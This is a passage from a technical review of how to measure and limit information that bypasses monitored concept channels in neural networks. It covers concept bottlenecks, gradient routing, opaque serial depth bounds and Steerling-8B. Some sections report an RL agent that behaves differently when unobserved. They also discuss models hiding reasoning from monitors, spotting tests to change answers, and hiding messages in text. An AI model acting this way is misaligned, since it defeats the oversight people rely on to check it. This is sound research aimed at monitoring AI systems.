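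| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the ordinary bottleneck got most of its accuracy from information that was not on the concept list. A comparison model that passed on only hard concepts scored 24.2% and 29.7% on those datasets, almost exactly what the heavy penalty gave, so these figures are probably close to the best accuracy the listed concepts can support. The penalty did little harm to the concept predictions, whose average accuracy on the bird dataset fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%.

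The Shapes3D results also show that even a small leak can matter. Under the light penalty, measured leakage was only 2.5%, yet the network still reached 100% accuracy on a task where the listed concepts alone support about 30%. On CIFAR-10, even the heavy penalty removed very little leakage. Almudévar and colleagues say that complete removal is difficult on highly varied data and may depend on the capacity of the underlying network.

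The penalty also made interventions more reliable. In ordinary bottlenecks, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error, because overwriting a concept's score also erases any other information encoded in it. With a light or medium penalty, corrections helped more than in any other design on most of the datasets where the concepts were informative. On the animal data, where leakage was already low, corrections helped all the designs about equally.

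These measurements have weaknesses. The leakage figures come from trained classifiers, so a result of zero means only that those classifiers found no leakage. When Makonnen and colleagues tested a similar measure on synthetic data, some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The datasets also lack variety. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that 72 used the same bird photographs, whose concept labels are noisy and partly missing.

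### Controlling which parts learn

A strict bottleneck restricts what can flow through a network. Gradient routing restricts what each part of it can learn. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the forward computation unchanged and put masks on the gradients during training. Ordinary backpropagation finds the gradient at a point v in the network by adding up the contributions from every later point u that uses it. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a weight α that depends on the training example:

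gradient at v = sum over u of α × (gradient at u) × (∂u/∂v)

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 along some connection, the example doesn't update the weights behind it. Suppose two regions contribute to a prediction, and each would normally receive a gradient of 0.4. With masks of 1 and 0, the first still receives 0.4 and is updated, while the second receives 0 and doesn't change.

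In a first test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They sent the gradients from digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and those from 5–9 to the other 16, with a penalty on large values. The network could reconstruct every digit from all 32 numbers. They then ran a version of the attacker test by training a new decoder on only the second half. The separation passed, because the new decoder could reconstruct 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0–4.

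For language models, they used the method to collect a capability in one place and then delete it:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On selected words in the unwanted material, reduce or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the extra ones do most of the learning.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

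One test of this method used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted data were the stories that mention forests or trees, about a fifth of the total. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more of the unwanted capability than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data. When all of them were labelled, filtering was the most robust to retraining. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to how much data was routed.

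In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove virology knowledge from a 700-million-parameter model. They sent the gradients for just 20 word fragments, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 dimensions in each of the first eight layers, and later deleted those dimensions. They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary web text, and tested whether retraining on two virology examples would restore the lost knowledge. The table shows the model's loss on each kind of text. Higher loss means worse predictions.

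| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| Virology, without the 20 fragments | 2.57 | 4.21 | 2.74 |
| General web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

Deletion alone was not selective, since it damaged performance on general text even more than on virology. The evidence for localisation is in the last column, where general text had almost recovered but virology was still 0.18 worse than at the start. At that point the model gave the correct next token in virology text about 17% less probability, on a geometric average, than it had at the start. The drop is measurable but far from complete removal, and the attempt to restore the knowledge was small.

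The second row matters because the loss extended to words that nobody had routed. Cloud and colleagues explain this by absorption, in which the chosen region learns features that are useful for related text. Those features also reduce errors on unlabelled examples, so there is less pressure on the rest of the network to learn them. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension, and words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" became associated with that dimension too.

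In a monitored network, an engineer could block gradients from examples of a named concept before they reach the side pathway, so that only the channel learns from those examples. Cloud and colleagues propose something similar: monitoring the region where a capability is localised and treating strong activity there as a sign that the model is using it. Absorption would help with incomplete labels, the problem that limits erasure, but it is a tendency found in experiments, not a guarantee. The side pathway would still be open in the forward direction, and unlabelled examples could still teach it the concept. The results are also sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask weights.

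Their reinforcement-learning experiment comes closest to the case of a network that behaves differently when nobody is checking. An agent on a small grid could reach either a diamond, which was the goal, or a ghost, which it was meant to avoid. Only some episodes were labelled with which one it had reached, and the agent could tell which squares were under oversight. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise. Cloud and colleagues instead routed the labelled episodes to separate diamond and ghost modules, then used only the diamond module. With 5% of the squares under oversight, this performed about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight. The approach requires behaviours that separate cleanly enough for one module to work alone, and they say this won't hold in general.

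### Bounding the hidden computation in a language model

A designer can limit a language model's opaque serial depth, which is the number of dependent steps the model can take between one readable token and the next. But a designer can't turn the model into a strict bottleneck by deleting its activations, because the model needs them to compute.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. The depth of a computation is then

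minimum over circuits of (length of the longest path from input to output)

where the minimum covers all circuits that compute the same function and aren't unreasonably large. Without the limit on size, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would make any computation look shallow. Finding the true minimum is usually intractable, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound, and the network itself is one such circuit.

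Gates that run in parallel count once toward depth, so adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps if you add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. If each neuron in a layer multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the products and applies an activation function, the layer's depth is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, however many neurons it has.

The same rules give a bound for Gemma 3 1B, a small transformer with 26 layers whose main representation has 1,152 numbers per token. In 22 of the layers, each token can draw on information from a window of 512 tokens. The longest path through one of these layers is as follows:

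| Step | Depth |
|---|---|
| Rescale the token's representation | 17 |
| Compute queries, keys and values from it | 12 |
| Rescale the queries and keys | 14 |
| Add position information and scale | 3 |
| Compare queries with keys | 9 |
| Turn the comparisons into weights over 512 tokens | 11 |
| Take the weighted sum of the values | 10 |
| Project the result back to full size | 12 |
| Rescale it and add it to the representation | 18 |
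| Rescale again for the feed-forward network | 17 |
| Run the feed-forward network | 28 |
| Rescale its output and add it | 18 |
| Total | 169 |

The other four layers draw on the whole text. At the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens, the two steps that sum over tokens are each 6 deeper, so these layers have a depth of 181. Reading in the token and producing the output add another 48:

22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

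An automated calculator takes seconds instead of hours, but it misses some shortcuts and so gives 5,728 for the same model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used it to suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are shallower than dense ones. Their example had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But it also had 28 layers instead of 48, and its depth was calculated for a much shorter text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

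### DiffusionGemma

These figures depend on which parts of the computation count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) studies a model for which this is disputed. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises them all together in up to 48 steps, rather than writing one token at a time. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens. It also passes on a vector for each position that blends the candidate tokens according to their probabilities, and this vector is a side pathway around the text.

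| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between steps are readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma is based on Gemma 4 26B A4B. It has 1.1 times that model's depth if people can read the states between steps and 28.6 times if they can't. In practice it usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would reduce the larger figure to about a third. The mixture-of-experts model has a higher bound than the dense 31B model, the opposite of what Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested.

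Engels and colleagues tested whether the states are readable by restricting the vectors to the model's most probable tokens. Keeping only the top eight at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%, didn't reduce performance on tests of coding, mathematics and science. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final text at the same or a nearby position, even in the first steps. The vectors therefore seem to consist mostly of guesses at the final text.

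This is good evidence that the model doesn't need most of the side pathway, but weaker evidence that the remaining part is readable, because the restricted vectors keep the exact probabilities of the surviving tokens. Those probabilities could carry extra information in their decimals, as soft concept scores do. Rounding the probabilities would test for this.

The final text can also omit a step that the model needed. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms and then replaced it, so the 3 never appeared in the finished text. DiffusionGemma was still about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 on a standard set of tests. But those tests ran over many canvases, which the model writes one after another, so hidden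 work within a single canvas may be harder to catch.

### A measure that developers can settle before training

Sheffield and colleagues judge DiffusionGemma differently. Its blended vectors didn't begin as imitations of human-understandable material, so they fail the criteria for readable steps described earlier. The model therefore counts as deep, regardless of what later analysis finds in the vectors. The researchers value that analysis but doubt that it can replace readable text, especially as models grow.

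The advantage of such a strict rule is that a developer can apply it before there is a model to test, using only the planned architecture, training recipe and intended use. Anyone closing a side pathway by design has to decide at that stage. The rule also disqualifies any token that training adjusts by passing gradients back through it from later computation, because such training can turn the token into a private code.

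Under this rule, repeating the whole network k times before each token multiplies the depth by k. A model that feeds its hidden state back into itself for 1,000 steps, instead of writing text, has 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. Memories stored as activations also add depth. Ordinary growth adds little by comparison. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues estimate that current trends would double the depth only every three to four years.

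The absolute numbers mean little on their own. Sheffield and colleagues calculate a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the earlier 4,490, mainly because they let a single gate perform more computation. They therefore recommend reporting a model's depth as a multiple of a known model's depth.

The measure can also count harmless computation as hidden thought. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, repeats a simple normalisation routine many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds about 12,200 to the depth. Each routine handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

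### Shallow computation and misleading text

A depth limit works best against hidden work that needs a long series of dependent steps, such as developing and revising a plan to escape oversight. A model that can't do all of this work in its activations has to write some of it down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests in which models struggled to evade a monitor when they had to reason in text to do a task well.

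However, the published bounds are too loose to rule out such work by themselves. Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules, looking up an entry in a table of 1,024 items has a depth of 10, so a depth of 4,490 would allow 449 successive look-ups, each depending on the last. A real 26-layer transformer almost certainly can't do anything like that. The bounds are more useful for comparing designs, where a 1,000-fold difference is hard to dismiss.

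Harmful behavior also doesn't always require depth. A model might need very few dependent steps to check whether a prompt looks like a test and choose a different answer if it does. A transformer can also do an enormous amount of work in parallel without adding depth. Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking total computation as well as depth in any system whose parts communicate through unreadable states, because a large group of such models could do far more hidden work than one model of similar depth.

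Training can also fit more reasoning into the same depth. Some researchers have trained models to do several steps in a single pass that they would otherwise write out, which removes those steps from the text without changing the measure. Engels and colleagues note that recent frontier models increasingly combine several facts without writing anything down.

Limiting hidden steps also doesn't make the visible ones truthful. The small models that Cox and colleagues studied had often settled on an answer before they wrote any reasoning, and this didn't require unusual depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can also, in principle, hide messages in ordinary-looking text. They suggest paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether performance falls, which resembles rounding a concept score. A paraphrase should destroy a code that depends on the exact wording, but it can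 also lower performance for reasons unrelated to hidden messages.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to infer a model's readability from its depth. Sheffield and colleagues report that its chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of the company's earlier models, although its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The cause is unclear, but they think a change in architecture may have contributed, since Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

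## The case for keeping a side pathway and measuring it

A strict bottleneck is only as accurate as its concept list allows, and the list nearly always leaves something out. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that annotating every training example with many concepts is expensive, and that it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need. Some pipelines avoid the labelling cost by getting their concepts from large pretrained models, but their bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. These pipelines also need concepts that people can put into words and a pretrained model that understands the field, so they don't suit some specialised tasks.

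A concept list is complete when I(Y;X|C) = 0, meaning that the input X adds no information about the correct answer Y once the concepts C are known. If the list is incomplete, the network must either get the missing information some other way or do without it. On the fourth view, engineers should keep a side pathway to carry that information, limit how much the output depends on it, and report the amount. This is an improvement only if the reported number accurately measures that dependence.

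### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. He splits the network's internal representation of a concept into a part C̄, which an intervention overwrites, and a remainder R, which can include a side pathway. With a single concept, leakage is benign when

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C) and I(Y;C̄|R) ≈ I(Y;C)

The first condition, sufficiency, requires the remainder to supply everything about the answer that the concept list leaves out. The second, localisation, requires the information about the concept to be in the part that people can overwrite. A second copy of the concept in R would violate localisation, because C̄ would add no new information.

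Sufficiency requires the side pathway to add as much information about the answer as the task allows. This is nearly the opposite of the monitor's condition, which requires the pathway to add no information about the output.

In the earlier AND example, where people monitor A and the side pathway carries B, sufficiency holds exactly, at 0.5 bit on both sides. Localisation doesn't quite hold, because A provides 0.5 bit about the output when B is known but only 0.311 bit alone. Overwriting A would still work perfectly, so localisation is stricter than interventions require when the concept and the side pathway act together.

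To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

1. Run the input through the network to get the concepts and the side pathway.
2. Overwrite every concept with its true value.
3. Compute the answer from the corrected concepts and the side pathway, and penalise mistakes in it.

With cross-entropy loss and a flexible enough final step, the lowest possible penalty is

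H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the network can lower the penalty only by putting more of the missing information into R. The proof assumes that interventions replace the concepts and leave R unchanged. The proof doesn't show that localisation will follow. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that localisation tends to follow, because using an available concept value is simpler than learning to build a second copy.

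He tested this on the bird photographs, keeping only 22 of the 112 attributes. One model had 22 concept neurons, 500 unlabelled side neurons and a linear final layer. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, against 47.6% for a strict bottleneck with the same 22 concepts, and it predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting the concepts of such a model had not improved its accuracy without the extra loss, but with the loss, corrections raised its accuracy above that of a strict bottleneck whose concepts were all correct. The results on four other dataset variants were similar.

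In another experiment, he trained an ordinary network with this loss but no penalty for mispredicting concepts. During training, he overwrote 22 of its neurons with the true concept values. The network learned to respond to these interventions, and its own activations at those neurons also came to track the concepts, with an average score of 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports the conjecture about localisation, although the model with concept labels scored much higher, at 0.94.

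### The objections he answers

The first objection to leakage is that it makes interventions unpredictable. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that this can happen, but his results show that it doesn't have to.

Another objection is that leaky models aren't interpretable. He replies that critics rarely give a testable definition of interpretability, and that his model does well on the usual measures. For each species, he compared the five largest final-layer weights in his model with those in a strict bottleneck. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, close to the 4.45 for two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starts. When the model was trained without the extra loss, only 2.01 matched.

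This comparison shows that the model gives the named concepts sensible weights. It is weaker evidence about the 500 side neurons, whose smaller weights can still add up to a large effect. The accuracy figures suggest they do, since the side pathway is the obvious source of the extra 26 percentage points.

He also argues that a strict bottleneck with an incomplete list of concepts explains no more than a leaky model does, and gets more answers wrong. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain the correct answer, but the aim of monitoring is to predict what the network will do, including its mistakes. Someone who knows the exact concept values in a strict bottleneck can always work out its output, even when that output is wrong, but they can't always do so when there is a side pathway.

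The remaining objection is that leakage is unsafe because it may let a network rely on shortcuts, such as a hospital's marking on an x-ray. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this objection legitimate but sets it aside as a general problem of neural networks. It is probably the most important of the three for a monitor, since a shortcut that nobody thought to name would pass through the side pathway.

### Testing with wrong concepts

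Correcting a concept is a fairly gentle test, because a correct concept and an accurate side pathway usually support the same answer. Accuracy can therefore improve even if the network relies mainly on the side pathway. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) added two harsher tests. One replaces an input's concepts with those of a randomly chosen input, and the other replaces its side pathway with random values.

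They used these tests to compare three ways of separating the side pathway from the concepts:

- Whitening rescales the activations of both pathways together, so that each has the same variance and no two correlate. They ran the procedure for only a few steps, because complete whitening can destabilise training.
- A cross-correlation penalty adds up the squared covariances between concept neurons and side neurons.
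- A mutual-information bound uses a second network that learns to predict the side pathway from the concepts. The penalty is the difference between how well it predicts true pairs and how well it predicts shuffled ones. Unlike the other two, this method can detect nonlinear dependence.

One dataset, CIFAR-100, has 100 image classes in 20 groups of five, and the concepts were the groups. The group alone allows at most 20% accuracy, so anything above that has to come from the side pathway. In the bird dataset, the attributes together determine the species, so the side pathway wasn't needed. The table gives accuracy in each test.

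| Data | Method | Normal use | Correct concepts | Random concepts | Random side pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Strict bottleneck | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | No separation | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-correlation penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mutual-information bound | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
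| Birds | Strict bottleneck | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Birds | No separation | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds | Cross-correlation penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Birds | Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Birds | Mutual-information bound | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

With correct concepts, the whitened model and the mutual-information model both identified the bird species 96% of the time. With random concepts, the whitened model was still right 60% of the time, so it could mostly do without the channel, while the mutual-information model fell to 19%. On CIFAR-100, neither linear method made any difference to the random-concept test. A network that passed the correct-concept test there could still name the right class 59% of the time when the channel held random concepts.

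The mutual-information bound was clearly the best of the three, but it didn't fully separate the pathways. Its 19% on the birds is far above the strict bottleneck's 2%. The method also reduced normal accuracy by three points on the birds and five on knee x-rays. When Zabounidis and colleagues used the original, noisier bird labels, even this model scored 54% with random concepts, against 73% in normal use. Networks seem to learn to ignore a channel whose labels are unreliable, and penalising dependence between the pathways doesn't improve the labels.

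Espinosa Zarlenga's intervention experiments used correct concepts. His model may well pass the harsher test too, since his loss rewards using the concepts, but the published intervention curves can't show whether it does.

### A score for dependence on the side pathway

Separation was only an indirect way to make predictions depend on the concepts. Debot and Marra point out that it isn't sufficient, as the AND example showed. It also isn't necessary, because the final step might not use what the side pathway contains.

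They measure dependence directly instead. They run the network normally, then run it again with the side pathway replaced by something that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same prediction:

SIS = P(prediction from c and r = prediction from c and a fixed r)

The score detects both failures used earlier to distinguish erasure from monitoring. In the AND example, fixing B at either value changes the output a quarter of the time, so the score is 75%. If the network instead reads A from a duplicate in the side pathway, fixing the duplicate makes the output constant, and the score falls to 50%.

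It is also easy to estimate. By a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 test inputs are enough to know the score to within about 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence. (Debot and Marra's own example says 2 points, but by the same formula that would take about 4,600 inputs.)

Because both runs produce probabilities, an engineer can also train on the difference between them. Debot and Marra penalize this difference, and the penalty's weight sets how much accuracy to trade for independence. They tested this on celebrity photographs and on pairs of handwritten digits that the network had to add.

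Networks trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the addition task, where the concepts were the digits and the side pathway could add no useful information. On that task, designs with a flexible final step stopped using the side pathway when trained with the penalty, and they stayed accurate. On the photographs, the most accurate version of one design with a linear final layer reached 84.94% accuracy without the penalty and 84.75% with it. In that design's judgments of whether a person was young, the penalty moved most of the weight from unlabelled neurons to concepts such as grey hair.

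The loss of accuracy can be much larger. On the addition task, designs with a linear final layer were accurate only when they depended completely on the side pathway. A linear layer can't compute a function such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present", so the network computes it elsewhere and sends the result through the side pathway. Designers choose linear final layers because people can read them, but this choice can make the network depend more on the side pathway, which people can't read. Another design predicts with logic rules that it learns itself. Such rules can in principle express these functions, but this design also failed to be both accurate and independent of the side pathway. When Debot and Marra gave it rules extracted from decision trees, it came close to perfect on both.

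Because the score is an average, it can hide rare but important uses of the side pathway. A network that used its side pathway on one input in a thousand would score at least 99.9%, and those might be the inputs where monitoring matters most. Reporting the score separately for high-stakes inputs would help, provided someone can identify them. The score also counts only changes in the final prediction, so it misses large shifts in confidence that leave the top answer the same.

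### Interventions that reach the side pathway

In most of these designs, correcting a concept leaves the side pathway unchanged. If a radiologist overrules a "bone spur" reading, side neurons that reflected the same mistake keep their old values. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues try to fix this by modelling how the concept and side pathways vary together (*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026).

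For each input, their network predicts an average value for every concept and every side variable, along with a covariance matrix for all of them. When someone corrects the concepts, the expected side variables change too:

new μ_r = μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (corrected c − μ_c)

Suppose a concept's score has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, and its covariance with one side variable is 0.5. Raising the score from −1 to 2 raises the side variable's mean by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The network converts the results into zeros and ones before the final layer reads them, so decimals can't carry extra information to that layer.

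With 20 side variables, the model did well on two datasets with shortened concept lists:

| Model | Birds, 22 of 112 concepts | Animals, 9 of 85 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| The same, with linked concepts | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Linked side pathway | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| Linked side pathway, with the intervention loss | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Opaque network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

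With the intervention loss that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed, accuracy on the birds rose above 90% once all 22 concepts were correct.

The most informative experiment was a stress test with 500 side variables. Without the intervention loss, correcting the concepts had almost no effect on accuracy, although the network predicted the concepts about as well as before. Adding the loss made corrections work about as well as they had with 20 variables. So the statistical link alone didn't keep the channel effective, and the intervention loss seems to have been mostly responsible for doing so.

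Marcou and colleagues note that the link between a concept and a side variable can be weak. If the two rise and fall together across inputs, the network can express this through their means and leave their covariance for each input close to zero, so a correction changes nothing. The covariance matrix also grows with the square of the number of variables. It has about 136,000 distinct entries for 522 variables and would have more than 500 million for a library of 33,000 concepts.

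Shrinking the side pathway doesn't necessarily limit its share either, because twenty yes-or-no variables can distinguish more than a million cases and the bird task has only 200 species.

### Steerling-8B

The largest model built on this view is Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs. Its concept module makes up 4% of its eight billion parameters. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens one block at a time, and each block can draw on earlier blocks.

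Madsen and colleagues first needed a list of concepts covering ordinary text. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 500 million tags, and an automatic pipeline grouped these into more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of text with these concepts. To check the concept names, people rated how well each name fitted a set of words associated with its concept. The pipeline's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the closest wrong names. This was a pilot on a sample, but human ratings are a better check than asking another language model.

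The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output head. It splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

- The known part, k̂, is a sum over the named concepts. Each concept has a learned direction, multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from h.
- The unknown part, û, is built in the same way from a much larger set of concepts that have no labels.
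- The residual, ε, is whatever remains after subtracting the other two.

The output head is linear, so the score (or logit) of each candidate token y is the sum of three terms:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the head's weight vector for that token. In the terms used so far, û and ε are both side pathways, because no human label describes either of them.

Several parts of the training are meant to make the known part do useful work:

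- The concept loss compares the activations with the labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the loss uses the probability that at least one masked token expresses it.
- Residual dropout removes ε at random, so that the model learns not to rely on it.
- The reconstruction loss trains û to match h minus the sum of the concepts that the labels say are present.
- The independence penalty pushes the covariance between k̂ and û towards zero. It adjusts only the network that computes the unknown activations.
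- Teacher forcing sometimes replaces k̂ with the version computed from the true labels, so that the language-modelling loss has less chance to hide extra information in the known activations. This happens every time at first and less often later. A similar substitution protects the output head from û while û is still unreliable.

The concept loss only loosely constrains where a concept appears. If a concept's activation is 0.01 at each of 150 masked tokens, the probability that at least one expresses it is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. A network can therefore nearly satisfy a label without locating the concept at any particular token.

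Madsen and colleagues report that their model's average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. They also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of compute, and found that the module reduced performance by a small, fixed amount that didn't grow with scale. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can include a long concept list and remain competitive.

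### The share that belongs to named concepts

To measure how much of the output passes through the concept module, Madsen and colleagues compute

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

and average it over held-out text. They find that this share rises with scale. It is a sound way to measure how small the residual is, but it counts unknown concepts as part of the concept module. For a monitor, the relevant share has only |k̂·W_y| on top, and the combined figure puts no floor under it:

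| Known part | Unknown part | Residual | Concept module's share | Known concepts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

Training could raise the combined share without making anything more readable. The reconstruction loss falls when the unknown part absorbs what the labels miss, because the residual shrinks. If the unknown part reproduced h perfectly and every known activation were zero, the combined share would be 1.

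Even a known-only share would need careful interpretation. The formula uses absolute values, so a known contribution of +5 and an unknown one of −5 both count in full, even though they cancel out. Also, if the known part added 5 to every token's logit, its share would rise without changing the probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits.

Debot and Marra's score would avoid these problems. Someone could replace both û and ε with their averages and count how often the model's preferred token changes. A language model would probably score poorly, since 33,000 topics and styles can hardly determine the next word, but the score would show how much of the model a reader can follow from the named concepts.

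### Does linear independence suffice?

Madsen and colleagues chose a linear independence penalty because the output head is linear. They argue that zero covariance between the known and unknown parts is exactly what concept attribution requires, because their contributions to any logit are then separable.

This is partly right. If the covariance between k̂ and û is zero, then so is the covariance between their contributions to any token's logit, because the head only takes weighted sums. The variance of their combined contribution to a logit is then the sum of their separate variances.

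The exact split of each individual logit follows from defining ε as the remainder and doesn't depend on independence. With no substitution or dropout, the three parts always add up to h, even if k̂ is a random vector, so an exact split can't show that the named concepts matter. If an engineer changes a known activation and holds ε at its old value, the logits change by exactly the predicted amount, but recalculating ε after the edit cancels the change.

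*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot et al., 2026) reports this problem in image classifiers. Many recent designs compute concept scores with one linear layer and the answer with another. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the concepts in between may place no real constraint on the answer. On a set of 100 image classes, such models were more than 85% accurate even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Steerling-8B has better protection, which comes from passing its activations through a nonlinear function and tying them to labels in training, not from its linear head.

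The unknown part of a network can have zero covariance with a concept and still encode it in the spread of its activations, and this can affect the output even with a linear head. Suppose the "sport" concept is fully on in sport text and fully off in other text. In sport text, the unknown part adds either +4 or −4 to the logit of "goalkeeper", with equal chance. In other text, it adds nothing. The average contribution is zero in both cases, so the covariance is zero and the penalty has nothing to correct.

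But the model then converts logits into probabilities, and this step isn't linear. If "goalkeeper" has a probability of 1% without the unknown part's contribution, a contribution of +4 raises it to about 36% and −4 lowers it to almost nothing, for an average of about 18%. The unknown part has made the word 18 times as likely in sport text while passing the independence test perfectly. The linear adversary in CB-LLM would also miss this effect.

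The comparison by Zabounidis and colleagues suggests that this may matter in practice. Their image models also had a single-layer final step, and on CIFAR-100 the random-concept result was 59% both with the cross-correlation penalty and without any penalty. Among models with 8 to 32 side neurons, differences in cross-correlation explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy with correct concepts, while estimated mutual information explained between 79% and 88%. The two measures were much closer on the birds. The penalty may also have failed only because training never brought the covariance to zero, so these results are evidence against relying on the penalty but don't prove that the network used a nonlinear code.

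The penalty also leaves a gap, because it applies to the known part k̂ and the unknown part û but not to the residual ε. Any concept information it pushes out of the unknown part moves into the residual unless the known part already accounts for it. Dropout discourages the model from using the residual but doesn't prevent it. On the celebrity photographs, Debot and Marra found that dropping the side pathway at random reduced dependence on it less than penalising the dependence directly did.

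The larger limit is that the accounts don't explain what happens before the concept module. The model computes the known activations from h, after the last transformer layer. The accounts may correctly show that "sport" added 2 to the logit of "goalkeeper" without showing why "sport" was active. The earlier layers might have determined the word first and then activated a topic to match, just as the bird model might recognise a crow before listing its attributes. The accounts could look the same either way. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that their guarantee covers specific questions about attribution, not every neuron or attention head.

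Their steering method doesn't show how much the known activations contribute when nobody is steering. It pushes the model towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to the hidden state in every layer from a chosen point onwards. This signal passes through the opaque layers as well as the concept module, so a change in the text shows only that the network as a whole responds to that direction. A more direct test would leave the transformer layers alone, replace the known activations with those from an unrelated passage, and keep û and ε fixed, much as Zabounidis and colleagues did with random concepts.

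## What does a passed removal test rule out?

CB-LLM and Steerling-8B both use linear tools to keep concepts out of the side pathway. These tools can miss a concept that another reader could recover nonlinearly or by using information the test withheld, such as the contents of the monitored channel or the answer to the task.

### Nonlinear readers

In the earlier example, the linearly guarded representation R is always 0 for one class and is −1 or +1 with equal probability for the other. Two hidden neurons are enough to recover the class every time. One computes max(0, R), the other computes max(0, −R), and their sum is 0 for the first class and 1 for the second.

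A reader doesn't even need hidden neurons if it can choose among more than two answers. Suppose a classifier scores three labels with the linear formulas −R, 0.5 and R, and outputs the label with the highest score:

| R | Score for "left" | Score for "middle" | Score for "right" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | left |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | middle |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | right |

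Each score has the same average in both classes, as linear guardedness requires. But the output is "middle" for every member of the first class and no member of the second, so it reveals the class completely.

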